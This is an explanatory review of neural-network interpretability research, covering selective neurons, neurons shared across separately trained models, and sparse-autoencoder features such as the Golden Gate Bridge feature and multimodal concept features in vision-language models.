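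Suppose four units represent four people. Rachel activates units 1 and 2, Monica 3 and 4, Joey 1 and 3, and Phoebe 2 and 4. Each pattern is unambiguous by itself, but Rachel and Monica together activate all four units, and so do Joey and Phoebe, so the two pairs can't be told apart. If each person had a separate unit, any combination could be identified. *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (University of Bristol, 2014) makes the same point with three characters from *Friends*.

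Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, to remember words. Each unit responded to many words when the network had to store one word at a time, but some units came to respond to only a single letter or word when it had to store several at once. In one network, for example, one of the 200 units responded only to "cot". The more words the network had to store at once, the more of these selective units it developed.

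#### When selective units appeared

The follow-up shows that the task alone is not enough. For Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, each word had three letters (strictly, sounds), one from each of three sets of ten, so there were 1,000 possible words. The networks had 200 hidden units and learned either 30 or 300 of these words, either singly or in lists of up to nine. The researchers then presented all 1,000 words one at a time and calculated, for every unit and letter,

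selectivity = lowest activation for any word with the letter − highest activation for any word without it

This is a demanding measure, because a single badly placed word can ruin the score. A unit counted as selective above 0.1, which requires a clear gap between the two groups of words. (The count also includes four units that did the reverse and were least active for one letter.)

| Training | Selective units | Recall of words not used in training |
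|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | None | 81% |
| 300 words, one at a time | None | 100% |
| 30 words, in lists | None | Very poor |
| 300 words, in lists | 33 | Excellent |

The 33 units covered 22 of the 30 letters according to the paper's list of units, or 23 according to its text. Five repetitions gave similar results, and selective units never appeared in the other three conditions.

According to the researchers, a network that has learned only 30 words can infer which of them produced a blended pattern. It then does badly on new words because it identifies them as words it has learned. With 300 words, too many combinations fit the same blend, so the network has to represent each letter separately. Selective units therefore appeared alongside better generalisation, although researchers usually attribute that ability to distributed codes.

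The letters in this task are also common. A given first letter appears in a tenth of the words, so a list of six contains it nearly half the time (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). In the three-feature example, sharing had no benefit at that rate. The two accounts therefore agree better than they first seem to, because both predict separate neurons for things that are often active together. One difference is that Elhage and colleagues' networks could drop a feature, whereas this network had to recall every letter. It also had units to spare, though it had to use them to store the order of the words as well.

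On average, removing a selective unit made the network fail on 25% of the words containing its letter and almost none of the others. But removing the most selective unit, which had a selectivity score of 0.99 for the letter "i", caused no errors on words containing "i". Removing another "i" unit, which scored only 0.42, made the network fail on all of them.

The design made letter units easy to learn because each letter already had its own unit in the input. This can't fully explain why they formed, since the same was true in the three conditions that produced no letter units. But the network only had to keep apart letters that were already separate in the input, which is easier than forming a unit for a person from many different photographs.

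Bowers and colleagues apply the argument to the cortex. For the hippocampus, where many concept cells are, they follow a 1971 proposal by David Marr that separate neurons let the brain learn quickly without overwriting what it already knows. Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, notes that deep networks often learn selective units even when they are trained on one item at a time and so don't have to hold several at once. In a small network trained to give the same answer to different photographs of a person, 16 of the 500 units each came to respond to one face.

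### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

If some features are worth a neuron of their own, networks trained separately on similar data should develop some of the same neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) counts these shared neurons, called Rosetta Neurons, in models of increasing size.

Researchers ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through two language models and correlated the activations of every feed-forward neuron in one with those of every feed-forward neuron in the other. Two neurons counted as a match only if each was the neuron in its model that correlated best with the other.

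The language models came from four families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The researchers also matched image-recognition models, including open versions of CLIP, with image generators, using 50,000 generated pictures and models of up to 5 billion parameters. In both cases the number of matches followed a power law:

matches = c × (number of neurons)ᵅ

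The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, so larger models have more matching neurons, but a smaller share of their neurons have a match. Suppose, for illustration, that two models with 100,000 neurons each have 5,000 matches, and α is 0.6. With ten times as many neurons, the number of matches rises by a factor of 10⁰·⁶ ≈ 4, to about 20,000, and the share of neurons with a match falls from 5% to 2%.

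The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so it could produce matches by chance. To check, the researchers applied it to untrained networks with random weights. They found few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with network size. In another control, they kept the trained models but shuffled the inputs, so that the correlations compared responses to different texts or images. This left only 20 to 100 matches, again with no trend by size.

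The fits are close, with R² around 0.99, but each curve is fitted to only three to six model sizes, and a power law fits three points easily. The similar exponents across families are better evidence. One family of image models, DINOv3, showed no clear trend. The researchers suspect this is because its training method constrains the network's intermediate activations.

#### Matched neurons become more selective

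In language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's writing weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. They used excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, to measure how far a few tokens stood out from the rest. The average excess kurtosis rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the others.

For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained all 20 images that most activated a neuron. As model size increased, the share of neurons that passed this test rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. Top images can make a neuron look more selective than it is, but that applies to both groups, so it can't easily explain why the share rose in one and fell in the other. Using its descriptions of the neurons, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at predicting which new images would activate a neuron, compared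 with 50% for guessing.

Matched neurons in larger language models also responded more often to specialised text, such as code and mathematics. One neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters responded to JavaScript. The researchers chose it using general text, then used it to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in six languages, about 6% of which was JavaScript. About 98% of what the neuron selected was JavaScript, compared with about 9% for an unmatched neuron chosen by the same rule, which was barely better than random selection. AlexNet's Monarch butterfly neuron did much worse, since most of its responses were false alarms, but the JavaScript test included no ordinary prose.

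The researchers always matched text with text or images with images, even for CLIP, where they used only the image encoder. The results therefore show that separately trained models share selective neurons, but not that any of these neurons respond to both a photograph and a name.

### Features competing for a limited number of neurons

To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues rank features by importance, meaning how much a feature helps the network reduce its errors. They assume that importance falls off as

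importance of the feature ranked r ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

Each feature has an isolation score, s. It compares how much of the variation in the feature's best neuron comes from that feature with how much comes from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the variation. The network maximises

Σ importance × log(1 + s)

while the sum of the scores can't exceed a budget proportional to N, the number of neurons. The logarithm gives diminishing returns. Raising s from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to a feature's logarithm, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09. At some point it is better to start isolating a less important feature than to make an isolated one cleaner still.

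The best allocation is

s = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows roughly as N^(1/β), and so does the number of features isolated well enough to produce a match. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β = 1.67. Suppose the cutoff in a small network is rank 1,000. With ten times as many neurons, it moves to about rank 4,000.

| Rank of the feature | Isolation in the small network | Isolation with ten times the neurons |
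|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 463 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 31 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The extra neurons let the feature ranked 2,000 stand out in a neuron for the first time and make the neurons for more important features much cleaner. Features beyond the cutoff stay mixed together, and each network mixes them differently, so their neurons don't match across networks. Neurons in two networks do match when the same feature dominates both. With a score of 2.2 in both networks, their expected correlation is about 0.7, and with a score of 31 it is 0.97.

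This accounts for both the growing gap in selectivity and the number of matches. It would also fit CLIP's Trump neuron, since Trump presumably appears in far more captioned photographs than most actors. But the researchers didn't measure β independently, and for any exponent below 1, some value of β above 1 will fit. They ran a simulation that recovered the predicted exponents, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into its artificial neurons, so it shows that the matching procedure can detect such a pattern, not that real networks allocate their neurons this way.

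### One learning rule for places and words

Limited capacity and simultaneous memories are both reasons to represent certain concepts separately. In *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations*, Haga, Oseki and Fukai (2025) get selective units from the simpler constraint that activity can't be negative. Their model tries to explain why the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex contain both concept cells and cells that respond to location, including grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points in a hexagonal pattern as an animal moves around.

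The model treats a walk through a room and a text as the same kind of data, a sequence of states. A state is a position in the room or a word. For every pair of states, the model calculates how strongly one predicts the other:

SI(s, s′) = log Σ γᵗ P(s′ occurs t steps after s) − log P(s′)

The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant events. With γ = 0.9, an event ten steps away has a weight of 0.35. Subtracting log P(s′) prevents common words such as "the" from appearing related to everything. The model sets negative values of SI to zero and then fits two short lists of numbers, x and w, for each state so that x(s) · w(s′) reproduces the result. Each number in x is the activity of one unit.

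Two constraints shape the units. No value in x or w may be negative, and a penalty discourages correlated activity between any two units. A further penalty keeps the values small. After random walks through a simulated room with 900 positions, 27.6% of the units had grid-like activity. When Haga and colleagues replaced the decorrelation penalty with one that favours sparse activity, the units resembled place cells instead.

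They then applied the rule to 124 million words of Wikipedia, with 300 units for 9,376 different words. Many units responded most to words on one theme, such as games or presidents. A unit counted as concept-specific if its ten strongest words were more alike in meaning than 95% of random word pairs. Allowing negative values made the units significantly less specific, even with the decorrelation penalty. Sparsity was not necessary, since both versions of the rule produced concept-specific units.

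The three-feature example suggests why nonnegativity matters. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every product x · w unchanged, so the products alone can't determine whether a concept gets its own unit. But a rotation will usually make some values negative, which the constraint doesn't allow. Spike counts can't be negative either, nor can the outputs of artificial neurons with a ReLU.

The units also help the model complete analogies. France activates a unit for French things and one for countries, while Paris activates the French unit and one for capitals. The model can therefore get from France to Paris by making the same change that takes it from Germany to Berlin, and changing just 2 of the 300 units works about as well as changing all of them. An older word-embedding method, CBOW, produced units that looked almost as specific when judged by their strongest words, but it failed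 when only a few units could change.

One learning rule can produce both kinds of unit, but each kind needs a different discount rate (γ). Grid-like units formed poorly when γ was 0.98 or less, and concept-specific units formed poorly when it was 0.95 or more. Haga and colleagues suggest that different parts of the hippocampus could work on different timescales, but it is unclear how real neurons would learn the rule.

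The word units are also broader than most concept cells. There are 9,376 words and only 300 units, too few for each word to have its own, so units represent themes that many words share. On average, a word's most active unit supplies only 5% of its total activity, so a typical word must use at least about 20 units, or 7% of the total. In the human hippocampus, an estimated 0.15% or so of neurons respond to a given concept.

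## Concept features recovered by sparse autoencoders

If most concepts have to share neurons, searching one neuron at a time will miss most of those concepts. A concept stored in superposition can still have its own direction across many neurons. A researcher can train a probe on labelled examples to find one concept's direction, but someone must first think of testing for that concept. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of many directions at once, without labels.

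### How a top-k sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that takes the activations of one layer, x, and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, use the top-k version, which consists of two equations:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

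Each number in z is the activation of one feature. The matrix W_enc holds the weights that compute each feature's activation from x, W_dec holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction x̂, and b is a constant offset. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ as close to x as possible.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has four features, with b = 0, k = 1 and reading weights equal to the directions. The layer's activations are (1.6, 0.9).

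| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum | Activation after ReLU and TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | (1, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Piano | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.24 | 0 |
| Volcano | (0, −1) | −0.9 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 1.82 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.46, 1.09), which is a distance of 0.24 from the real activations. With the ReLU alone, the "San Francisco" feature would also stay active, and the reconstruction would overshoot the first neuron's activation by almost 1.5. The feature can be specific to the bridge even though neither neuron is. People or other models name the features after training, by looking at what activates each one.

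The dictionary that Lanza and colleagues study has 131,072 features and a k of 256, so about 0.2% of the features are active for any image patch or word. This is close to the estimated 0.15% of hippocampal neurons that respond to a given concept, but the similarity is not meaningful because the people who trained the dictionary chose k.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature of this kind comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They limited the number of active features by adding a penalty on total activation to the training loss, rather than by fixing k. Fewer than 300 features were active at a typical token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's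 activations, so the dictionaries may leave about a third of it unexplained.

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation every time. It also responded to pictures of the bridge.

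The response to pictures is surprising because the dictionary was trained only on text, so nothing in its training rewarded using one feature for both a name and a photograph. The most likely explanation is that Claude 3 Sonnet, which accepts images, already represented the two along a similar direction.

Most of the features also did not closely match any single neuron in earlier layers. Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary and searched all earlier layers for the neuron whose activations correlated best with each feature's. For 82% of the features, the highest correlation was 0.3 or less.

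To test whether the bridge feature affects what the model writes, Anthropic researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced a public demonstration of the altered model, which kept bringing up the bridge in its answers. The effect is specific enough to rule out general disruption. But the feature never reaches that level in normal use, so the result doesn't show what it does at ordinary levels.

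#### What the feature responds to weakly

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The text matched well for the strongest activations. Some weaker ones were on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of the feature's activations are on text unrelated to the bridge, so naming the feature after its top examples gives false confidence in the label. AlexNet's Monarch butterfly neuron had the same problem.

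Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations matter most to the model's behaviour, and that setting the weakest to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. A commenter on the post explains why weak activations might still matter. If a later feature combines the bridge feature with one for positive sentiment, someone who understands the bridge feature only at high values will misread the combination when the bridge feature is weakly active.

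It is less clear how often the feature fails to respond to the bridge, because the researchers found this hard to measure and the Wikipedia sentences are only a basic check. The researchers also give examples of features that respond to images but don't report how many there are, so the bridge feature could be typical or unusual.

### Eyes in prose, typed characters and code

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe features that respond both to a word and to text-based drawings of what it names. The drawings were in ASCII art, which arranges typed characters into a picture, and SVG, a code that lists shapes with their positions and colours. Both formats are text, so no image encoder is involved. An eye in SVG can be a single line of code specifying a black circle. That line doesn't look like an eye or contain the word "eye", so spelling can't explain why a feature responds to both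 the line and the word.

In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the @ signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, and to the circles used as eyes in an SVG face. The researchers had removed all comments that might have identified the drawings.

The response depended on what came before. An @ by itself did not activate the feature, but two of them did after an underscore and a few slashes had suggested the top of a head. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the response disappeared. A dog drawn by a person at first activated no nose feature, because its nose came before its eyes in the code. Moving the nose after the eyes activated the feature. The model reads the code in order, so an early circle could represent anything. The human neuron for Shrek similarly responded to "he" only when the previous sentence had mentioned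 Shrek.

Context can also make a feature respond to the wrong part of an image. When the researchers moved the curves of the dog's mouth and tail away from its eyes, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar.

They also asked a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to draw a smiley face. When they pushed a feature for saying "smile" below zero, the model drew a frown instead, and a weaker push produced a straight mouth. Features that promote a word worked better for this than features that respond to the thing itself. Recognising a smile and drawing one may therefore depend on partly different features, even if both are labelled "smile".

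Anthropic presents this work as preliminary, comparable to a few minutes' talk at a lab meeting. It hand-picked the examples and does not estimate how often the eye feature responds to circles that aren't eyes.

### How many features are multimodal

Two studies from 2026 reported counts rather than individual examples. Lanza and colleagues examined the first 5,000 features in a dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that accepts images. For each feature, they collected the five examples with the highest average activation over the image patches and the five with the highest average over the words. They then had a larger model, LLaVA-72B, try to write one label for the pictures and one for the texts.

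If a feature had both labels, the researchers compared them using the text encoders of CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. A feature counted as multimodal if its labels had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with both encoders. Otherwise, the researchers assigned it to the modality whose label fitted its examples better. This gave 2,291 textual features, 470 visual and 132 multimodal. The remaining 2,107 fell into none of these groups.

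Only 249 features had both labels, and how many of them counted as multimodal depended heavily on the threshold.

| Similarity required | Multimodal features | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 223 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 132 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 23 | 9% |

The model and its dictionary are the same in every row. Lanza and colleagues chose 0.8 as a compromise between coverage and consistency. A better-founded choice would start from how similar the labels of unrelated features are, since two short phrases can score fairly high without meaning the same thing.

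The procedure may also make the two labels more alike than they should be, because LLaVA-72B was given the accompanying question and answer when it labelled the pictures, and the accompanying picture when it labelled the texts. The texts also have the same weakness as those in the study by Xu and colleagues, because the model had just processed a picture of what they describe.

The choice of test data also affects the number of multimodal features found. When Lanza and colleagues repeated the analysis of the first 1,000 features with pictures and questions from another dataset, they found 9 instead of 19. These numbers are small, but both analyses used the same dictionary.

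#### Two labels that do not match

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found far more features with both labels. In an ordinary top-k dictionary for Qwen2.5-VL, another language model that takes images, 66–77% of the labelled features had both a picture label and a text label, depending on the layer. But a language model rated the two labels as consistent for only 29–33% of these. One feature, from a modified dictionary described below, responded to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire".

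Much of the gap between the two studies may come from how they labelled features. Lanza and colleagues asked a model to look at five partly masked pictures and name what they had in common. Liao and colleagues tested a similar one-step method, and it labelled only 66.4% of features in one layer. A two-step method, in which one model described each picture separately and another summarised the descriptions, labelled 98.8%. For a feature that responded to Big Ben, the one-step method identified no common characteristic in the pictures, while the two-step method produced a description of a tall, ornate clock tower. A feature without a visual label may therefore still respond to something recognisable.

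Liao and colleagues also changed how the dictionary was trained. They divided each image into regions, using the model's attention and the distance between patches, and penalised features that were active in several regions at once and regions that activated many features. In every layer, this raised the share of multimodal features with consistent labels but left fewer multimodal features overall. Multiplying the share of labelled features that were multimodal by the share of those with consistent labels gives the percentage of all labelled features that had consistent labels in both modalities.

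| Layer | Ordinary dictionary | With the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 24% |
| 10 | 25% | 18% |
| 15 | 22% | 14% |
| 20 | 20% | 18% |

In three of the four layers, the loss of multimodal features outweighed the gain in consistency.

### Why dictionaries for CLIP split by modality

CLIP trains its two encoders to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so a dictionary trained on those embeddings might be expected to contain mostly shared features. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found the opposite. They trained dictionaries on CLIP and three other models and gave every feature a modality score:

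modality score = average activation for images / (average for images + average for text)

A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally active for both modalities. In all four models, the most common scores were close to 0 or 1. When the researchers weighted features by how strongly the embeddings use them, almost all of the weight was on features for a single modality.

The split reflects the modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions of the shared space. The embeddings of two random pictures are typically more similar than those of a picture and a caption.

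CLIP's training allows this gap. Suppose every image embedding is a meaningful part plus the same vector u, and every text embedding is a meaningful part plus the same vector v. If u and v are at right angles to all the meaningful parts, then, ignoring the rescaling of embeddings to equal length,

similarity = (meaningful part of image · meaningful part of text) + u · v

The last term is the same for every pair. CLIP learns by choosing the right caption over the wrong ones, and adding the same number to every similarity doesn't change the choice. In the earlier Spider-Man example, raising all three similarities by 0.1 would multiply each exponential by the same factor and leave the probability at 0.67. But a dictionary still has to reconstruct u and v, so it needs some features for images and others for text.

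A few such features would be enough for u and v, so the gap alone doesn't explain why nearly all the others split too. Papadimitriou and colleagues show that TopK can exaggerate small differences. Suppose a photograph of a surfboard gives the "surfboard" feature a weighted sum of 0.30, its caption gives 0.28, and a feature needs 0.29 to be among the k largest. The feature is then active only for the photograph, although its direction is almost equally suited to both. In the actual dictionaries, many directions separated images from text poorly, even though their features were active for only one of them.

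The researchers looked for links between such features by calculating a bridge score for each pair. The score is high if the two features point in similar directions and are active for matching pictures and captions. For example, a feature for pictures of surfboards connected to a group of features for different descriptions of surfboards.

This is compatible with the Golden Gate Bridge result. CLIP's image and text encoders have separate weights, and CLIP compares only their final embeddings. In a language model that takes images, the same layers process both images and text, and Templeton and colleagues examined a layer halfway through such a model.

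### Attempts to recover the shared concepts

In February 2026, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argued that ordinary dictionaries miss shared features because reconstruction alone doesn't determine which directions to learn. Many dictionaries reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well. They proposed choosing among them by assuming that a truly shared concept has the same energy, or average squared activation, in both modalities:

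average of z² over images = average of z² over text

In practice, they added a small reward to the training loss for giving a picture and its caption similar feature activations:

loss = reconstruction loss − β × similarity(z for image, z for caption)

With β around 0.0001, the reward is small enough to have little effect on reconstruction.

Such a reward could create the shared features it is meant to find. The researchers tested this on artificial data whose correct features they knew, scoring each dictionary on how well its features matched them. When shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities, the ordinary dictionary scored 0.29 and the new version scored 0.52. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the reward did not seem to create shared features.

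They then trained both versions on six models like CLIP and measured the ratio of picture-caption alignment that came from features active in both modalities to alignment that came from features active in only one. In the smallest CLIP model, this ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.2. The paper reports increases of more than tenfold across models, but in the other five the ratio rose by factors of 1.6 to 3.9. When the researchers removed every feature active in only one modality, the modality gap nearly disappeared, and retrieval recall fell by 0.125 in the smallest CLIP model and by at most 0.021 in the others. In this account, shared features carry the meaning that connects pictures to captions, and the features behind the gap carry information such as whether a picture is badly cropped.

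#### Same concept, different directions

In June 2026, Lee, Kwon and colleagues replied in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that the equal-energy method rests on a false assumption, because the same concept can have different directions for images and text. They trained one dictionary on images and another on text, then looked for features that were active for the same image-caption pairs. One pair of features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 but a cosine similarity of only 0.58 between their directions.

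In that case, reconstruction and alignment conflict. If the cosine similarity between the two directions is ρ, a single shared feature does best by pointing halfway between them, and it loses this share of the squared activation:

loss from sharing = (1 − ρ) / 2

For baseball, this is (1 − 0.58) / 2 = 0.21, so a shared feature would miss 21% of the squared length that a separate feature could reconstruct exactly.

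Lee and colleagues therefore keep the two dictionaries separate and match their features afterwards, choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation. They tested how well the feature activations work for finding a picture's caption and for classifying photographs, using CLIP and the same total number of parameters for each method. The "group penalty" in the table is smaller when a picture and its caption use the same feature than when they use two different ones.

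| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| The same, with the equal-energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| The same, with the group penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching afterwards worked best for captions, and for photographs it worked almost as well as the group penalty, without a higher reconstruction error. The equal-energy reward did not help here. Dhimoïla and colleagues used another type of sparse autoencoder and tested retrieval with reconstructed embeddings instead of feature activations, so this is not a direct replication.

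The evidence for different directions needs one more control, because two dictionaries trained separately can learn different directions even from the same data. Lee and colleagues could have trained two dictionaries on images alone and matched them in the same way. The similarity between those matched directions would show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from modality. The matching also pairs every usable feature, whether or not it has a real counterpart, so the number of pairs does not measure the number of shared concepts.

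### Whether the method finds the features or makes them

Neurons are part of CLIP itself, but features come from a second network, the sparse autoencoder, and depend on the size, sparsity penalty and training data that researchers choose for it.

Dictionary size strongly affects which features a sparse autoencoder finds. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary split into two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Features can also split by modality. Lee and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that a large enough dictionary will learn separate features for a concept in images and in text whenever their directions differ. A dictionary that is too small merges directions that are close together, even if they belong to different concepts. The same model could therefore appear to have many multimodal features when examined with a small dictionary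 and few with a large one.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes absorption, in which a specialised feature carries information that a more general one would be expected to carry. For example, a San Francisco feature might not activate for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge because the bridge feature already represents the city. This would look like a failure to detect San Francisco, although the information is still in the model's activations.

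Dictionaries trained from different random starting points also differ. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five dictionaries, each with 4,096 features, on the same embeddings. After matching the features as closely as possible, they found an average similarity of only 0.16 between dictionaries. For the 512 most heavily used features, which account for about 99% of the total activation, the average was 0.92. They take this as evidence that the important features are really in the model.

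That answer works well for heavily used features such as "red" or "two women", but less well for the closest counterparts of concept cells. Rare, specific concepts are mostly in the unstable part of the dictionary, where the researchers saw coherent features for yaks and Valentine's hearts. A feature for one actress would probably be there too. Each rare concept contributes so little to reconstruction that training may or may not learn a feature for it, so the instability doesn't prove that such features are artificial.

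Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary was more likely to have a feature for a concept that appeared more often in the training text. They checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). A dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency exceeded roughly one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million working features, the cutoff was around one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, so a missing feature often reflects the size of the dictionary rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

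#### Controls for labels and steering

Labels written by another model can also introduce errors. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, treat a label as a hypothesis that has to predict the feature's activations on new examples, including ones chosen to be misleading. For a bridge feature, these could be photographs of other red suspension bridges. They also describe a control in which researchers trained dictionaries on networks with randomised weights. In several of the settings tested, the resulting features had overall interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained networks. A high average score therefore does not by itself show that a dictionary has found something the network learned.

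Steering is a partial answer, because a meaningless direction is unlikely to make a model talk about one bridge. But it can go wrong in two ways. Replacing a layer's activations with an edited reconstruction also removes everything the dictionary failed to capture. The remedy is to add only the change:

new activations = old activations + W_dec · (new z − old z)

The other problem is that an edit can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction that combined two parts. One part varied with the concept but had no influence on the output, and the other could influence the output but was normally inactive. Copying activations along this direction changed the model's answer, even though neither part affected the answer in ordinary use.

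The dictionary trained only on text is still the best evidence that a method can find multimodal features without creating them. Nothing in its training favored merging a picture with a name or separating them, yet the bridge feature responded to both.
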